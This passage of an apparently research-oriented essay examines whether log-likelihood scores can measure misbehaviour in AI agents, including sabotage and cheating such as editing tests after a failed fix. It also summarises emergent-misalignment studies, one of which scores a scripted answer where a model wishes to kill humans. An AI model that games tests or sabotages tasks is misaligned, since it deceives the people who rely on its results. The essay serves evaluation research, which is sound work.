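| C | −5 | −1 | −3 | −3 | −2, +2, 0 |

A and C have the same mean log-likelihood but give higher likelihoods to different actions. B's log-likelihood for each action is 10 nats lower than A's, so the two have the same pattern across actions. Subtracting each agent's mean leaves numbers that serve as its coordinates on a map, where A and B share a point and C is elsewhere.

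The idea started with plain language models. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) placed 1,018 models on a map by the log-likelihoods they gave to a fixed set of texts. Agents are harder to map because their actions affect which histories they encounter.

### Why a distance between scores can reflect behaviour

The map is meant to approximate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two agents' trajectories:

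$$K_{ij} \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P_i}\!\left[\log \frac{P_i(\tau)}{P_j(\tau)}\right] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P_i}\!\left[\sum_t \log \frac{\pi_i(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_j(a_t \mid h_t)}\right]$$

The second form omits the environment's factors because they are the same for both agents and cancel. The environment still affects the average, which is taken over the trajectories that agent i produces when it acts. The map replaces these trajectories with the shared reference ones.

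To see why squared differences in log-probability are relevant, let Y be the log-ratio of the probabilities that agents i and j give to an action. The average of e⁻ʸ over agent i's own choices is exactly 1, because it is the sum of agent j's probabilities. For small Y, e⁻ʸ is about 1 − Y + Y²/2, so the average of Y is about half the average of Y². *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) uses half the variance of the log-ratio instead, which ignores any constant difference between two models' log-probabilities.

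Let D² be the average squared difference between two agents' coordinates, taken over all recorded steps. With T̄ for the mean length of the reference trajectories, the theorem of Fujikawa and colleagues is

$$\Big|K_{ij} - \tfrac{\bar T}{2} D^2\Big| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon^3\, \bar T_i}{6} \;+\; \frac{\varepsilon^2 \lambda\, T_{\max}}{2} \;+\; \frac{\mu^2}{2\bar T}$$

Here ε is the largest log-ratio at any step, and λ is the distance between the reference trajectories and the agents' own, on a scale from 0 to 1. T̄ᵢ is the average length of agent i's own runs, T_max is the longest a run can be, and μ is the average log-ratio of a whole reference trajectory. The first term is the error of the approximation for small Y, and the last comes from subtracting the means.

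The middle term covers the mismatch in histories and grows with the length of the run. Suppose two agents never differ by more than 22% in the probability of any action (ε = 0.2), λ is 0.1, and every run takes 25 steps. The mismatch term is then 0.05 nats, and the divergence is at most 0.5 nats. At 250 steps, both figures are ten times larger. In practice λ tends to rise too, because longer runs give the agents more chances to act differently.

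One could instead add up each trajectory's scores and compare the totals, but the mismatch term would then grow with the square of the trajectory's length. In the 25-step example, it would be 1.25 nats, which is more than the largest possible divergence, so the bound would be useless.

The probabilities that different language models give an action can easily differ by a factor of a thousand, which is well outside the range where the theorem is informative. So the evidence for the map comes mainly from experiments.

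### How well the map matched real runs

In the first experiment, eight models attempted the same tasks in the household simulation ALFWorld. For the 988 tasks that all eight completed, Fujikawa and colleagues had every model score every trajectory, so they could measure the divergence directly for all 28 pairs of models. The step-level distances put the pairs in almost the same order as the measured divergences, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.95.

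The step-level estimate was too high by a median factor of 7.5, and the whole-trajectory version by a factor of 74. The step-level estimate stayed 7.5 to 7.6 times too high even as the number of reference trajectories increased from 100 to 3,200.

The conditions were also favourable, because each model's own runs made up an eighth of the reference trajectories. When the references came from only two of the eight models, the rank correlation was still high, at 0.88.

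In the second experiment, which used 100 models, the coordinates predicted success on household tasks at r = 0.88, compared with 0.20 for the mean log-likelihood. Each model's prediction came from the measured success rates of the models nearest to it on the map. The typical error was 9 percentage points.

The same coordinates did less well in other environments. They beat parameter count at predicting success in a text adventure and on a test of calling software functions. On MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks, parameter count reached 0.64, while the coordinates alone reached 0.28 or 0.56, depending on the method.

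Neighbours on the map also tend to act alike. On the household tasks, a model's action sequences were closer to those of its five nearest neighbours than to those of other models, by 0.88 standard deviations. The difference was 0.40 for the five models nearest in size. It was still 0.60 when the neighbours had to come from a different model family, so family resemblance doesn't explain all of it. The effect faded at around the thirtieth neighbour. Each model ran each task only once.

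### The level and the pattern

A script likelihood measures only the level of a model's scores, which predicted little. Predictions from the raw scores were about as accurate as those from scores with the mean subtracted, provided that the predictor had a model's scores for all 10,388 recorded steps. The information is therefore lost by reducing the scores to one number, not by leaving the mean in.

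The level also depends on the software around the model. On a customer service benchmark, Fujikawa and colleagues gave twelve models extra help and rescored the same recorded actions. Showing a model relevant older steps raised the mean by 9.6 nats per action (the median over models). Asking it to reason before acting lowered the mean by 6.2. At that rate, reasoning alone would lower the log-likelihood of a four-action script by about 25 nats. Some of this may be a real change in what the agents would do, but we can't tell how much from the level.

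None of this validates scoring models on a hand-written sabotage script. Models produced the reference trajectories while doing harmless tasks. ALFWorld's actions are also short commands, which leave little room for the differences in wording that dominate the likelihood of a script containing messages to a user. Two agents can match closely on household chores and still differ in a situation that the reference trajectories never reach, such as a chance to cheat unobserved.

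The predictions also depended on rollouts from the other 99 models. To test whether the pattern predicts a held-out model's rate of sabotage, an evaluator would need recorded sabotage from several models and measured behaviour rates for many more. Nobody seems to have done this experiment, though it would be worthwhile.

### Comparing two checkpoints of one model

An evaluator may get more useful results by comparing a model with an earlier checkpoint of itself (a version saved earlier in training). The two checkpoints split text into the same tokens and usually write in a similar style, so fewer irrelevant differences affect the score.

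*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compares the probability that three versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model give to the same scripted answer. In the script, a user asks the model for a wish, and it wishes it could kill humans who are dangerous to it. The version trained as an assistant gave this answer a much lower probability than the original text predictor did, and the gap widened as the answer became more unethical. Further training on insecure code, which is known to make models misbehave more broadly, raised the probability back to about the original level.

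The likelihood of a fixed answer can show a large change in a model. But a text predictor also gives more probability than an assistant does to many kinds of text an assistant wouldn't write, and the score doesn't distinguish that from a preference for killing people.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, tested when such comparisons can be trusted. They trained a small model, Pythia 2.8B, on pairs of answers, one of which people had preferred. At each checkpoint they measured how often the model gave the preferred answer the higher likelihood, and how often a judge preferred answers the model wrote itself to a baseline's. Early in training the two measures rose together. Once the model had moved far enough from its starting point, the likelihood measure kept rising while the judge preferred the model's own answers less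 often.

The experiment used one small model and concerned the general quality of answers, but it still suggests that the checkpoints being compared should be close together. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) goes further and argues that preference learning should be evaluated by how often people prefer what the model writes.

A change in the score also needs a control, because any further training shifts a model's probabilities a little. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which asks models multiple-choice questions before and after training, counts a shift as misalignment only if it is larger than the shift that harmless training data produces in the same model. An evaluator comparing checkpoints on a script could train a copy of the model on harmless data and score that copy on the same script.

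Researchers can check the scores against rollouts by running several checkpoints on a task where the agent cheats often enough to measure how often it does so, then seeing whether the scores rank the checkpoints in the same order as their cheating rates. If they don't, there is no reason to trust the scores on tasks where cheating is too rare to measure.

### Pairing a harmful action with a harmless one

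Much of what moves a script's likelihood has nothing to do with misbehaviour, as in the dilution example. A second script that resembles the first but contains no misbehaviour can absorb some of this. The evaluator looks at the change in the difference:

$$\Delta \;=\; \big[\log L_{\text{new}} - \log L_{\text{old}}\big]_{\text{harmful}} \;-\; \big[\log L_{\text{new}} - \log L_{\text{old}}\big]_{\text{harmless}}$$

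Suppose further training raises the log-likelihood of the bug-fix script from −200 to −190 nats, and that of a matching script with an honest repair from −180 to −172. Then a better fit to the author's style probably accounts for 8 of the 10 nats, leaving only 2 unexplained.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, made this comparison with single answers. They trained three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on reckless advice about extreme sports. They then scored pairs of answers, one acceptable and one misaligned, to unrelated questions under the original model and each copy.

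The likelihoods shifted in the right direction almost every time. In the main set of 50 pairs, the misaligned answer became more likely relative to the acceptable one in all 50 for the medical and financial models and in 49 for the sports model. One of the three trained models had written both answers in every pair, which might have favoured it, but the likelihoods for the other two shifted by similar amounts.

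The size of the shift was less useful for predicting how often a model gives misaligned answers. The three models shifted by nearly the same amount on ten further pairs (0.290, 0.296 and 0.290 nats per token), but when they wrote their own answers to a larger set of questions, 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of those answers were misaligned. Haseeb and Tahir say the measure doesn't directly estimate this rate.

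Their interventions on the models are a little more encouraging. Switching off five attention heads (small components of the network) in each of the three models reduced the preference for misaligned answers by 0.066, 0.148 and 0.110. In a test on other questions, replacing the same heads' output with the original model's lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 16, 38 and 31 percentage points. The models rank in the same order by size of reduction in both tests, though three models are not many.

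A paired comparison can also mislead because it leaves out everything else the model might do. If an agent gives the harmful command a probability of 2% and the harmless one 8%, the other 90% goes to other actions. If training then halves the harmless command's probability and leaves the harmful one's at 2%, the ratio of harmful to harmless doubles, but the agent is no more likely to issue the harmful command.

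*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes a similar effect in real training. Models trained to prefer one answer over another gave less probability to both, and some of the probability lost by the preferred answer went to answers with the opposite meaning. An evaluator should therefore look at both scores, not just the difference, and sample some answers to see where the rest of the probability went.

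Nobody appears to have tested matched pairs on agents that act over several steps. Testing them there would mean running the agent at both checkpoints and counting the harmful actions at each.

### Scoring one decision in the agent's own history

An evaluator can also let the agent work normally, stop it when it could cheat, and score only the harmful action. The history is then on-policy, and no scripted steps follow.

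Suppose the evaluator has collected 200 moments from the bug-fix agent's runs, each just after a repair has failed. If the probability of a test edit averages 0.05% over these moments, letting the agent continue once from each would produce an average of 0.1 edits, with about a 90% chance of none. The evaluator can get the 0.05% directly from the scores. If the agent has a failed repair in 20% of its runs, it would cheat straight after one in about 1 in 10,000 runs.

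The calculation has to include every harmful action, not only the scripted one, since the agent might delete the test instead. If the agent reasons before acting, the evaluator has to sample the reasoning before scoring the action. A sample of 200 moments can also miss rare temptations. If the agent is tempted in only one moment out of 1,000 but cheats in half of those moments, the sample will most likely contain none of them and the estimated average will be far too low.

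*GUI-Libra* (2026), a paper about agents that operate phones and websites, works out when scores at recorded moments can predict how well an agent does in live use. For a task of at most H steps, it proves that

$$P(\text{success}) \;\ge\; 1 - H\,C\,(1 - M - \eta)$$

M is the average probability that the agent takes the recorded action, and η is the average probability that it takes a different action that would also have been correct. C measures how much more often some situation occurs in the agent's runs than in the recordings. The result assumes that a run fails only if some action was wrong, and that the recordings cover every situation the agent reaches.

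On a ten-step task with M = 0.90, η = 0.08 and C = 1, the agent is guaranteed to succeed at least 80% of the time. If C is 2, the guarantee drops to 60%. If the evaluator knows only M and assumes that every unrecorded action is wrong, there is no guarantee. For sabotage, the uncounted actions are the other ways to cheat, so leaving them out makes the agent look better than it is rather than worse.

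Tests on harmless tasks suggest that scores on individual steps can help predict live performance. *OpenCUA* (2025) checks an agent's first choice of action at each step of 100 recorded computer tasks, and often accepts more than one action as correct. The results correlated clearly with success in live tasks limited to 15 steps. But this method tests an agent's most probable action, and sabotage is usually very improbable. The multiple-choice tests of misaligned actions are closer to sabotage in subject, but they end once the model answers.

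An evaluator can check the sabotage scores by restoring the saved moments and letting the agent continue many times from each. It makes sense to start with the moments where the scores predict sabotage often enough for the evaluator to count it.

*The Replay Gap* (2026) shows why the agent's own histories matter and how to run such a check. It interrupted live coding agents, let a different model take over, and compared the result with continuations by the original model. When the switch came early, the new model's first action differed in 74% to 77% of cases. The original model also departed from its earlier run in 6% to 35% of cases, so a check needs these control runs to measure normal variation.

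A saved moment can be hard to restore. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They reproduced 42 runs by restoring the recorded settings, and 68 when they also reset the random-number generator before each interaction. Most of the difference was in the printed output rather than the database or the test results, but the agent reads that output before it decides what to do.

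### Choosing which scenarios to run

Perhaps the least demanding use of these likelihoods is choosing which scenarios to run. An evaluator who has 1,000 scenarios but can run only 200 could compute the likelihood the model gives to a scripted harmful action in each, then choose most of the 200 from those with the highest likelihoods. The likelihoods only have to pick scenarios better than chance, and don't have to be accurate, because the rollouts measure how the model behaves.

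No published test of this seems to exist for likelihoods. The nearest thing is a method for finding faults in agents' work. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) trains a low-compute predictor to rank the steps of a recorded run by how much an evaluator would learn from replaying them. Its rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.29 for a ranking based only on the structure of the run. Replaying steps still worked better but took 7 to 11 runs of the model per recording. The paper recommends the predictor when even that takes too much compute.

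A harmful command may score highly in a scenario just because the file names are easy to guess, which would distort a ranking of scenarios by likelihood. Subtracting the score of a similar harmless command in the same scenario should help.

The evaluator also has to run some low-scoring scenarios to estimate how many cases the ranking missed. Suppose the agent cheats in 20 of the 100 highest-scoring scenarios and in 2 of a random 100 from the other 900. That implies about 18 cases among the 900, so the ranking has found only around half of the total. It still makes the search more efficient, because cheating is ten times as common in the top 100. But an evaluator who ran only the top 100 would not know about the other half, and might report a cheating rate of 20% when the true rate across all 1,000 scenarios is about 4%.
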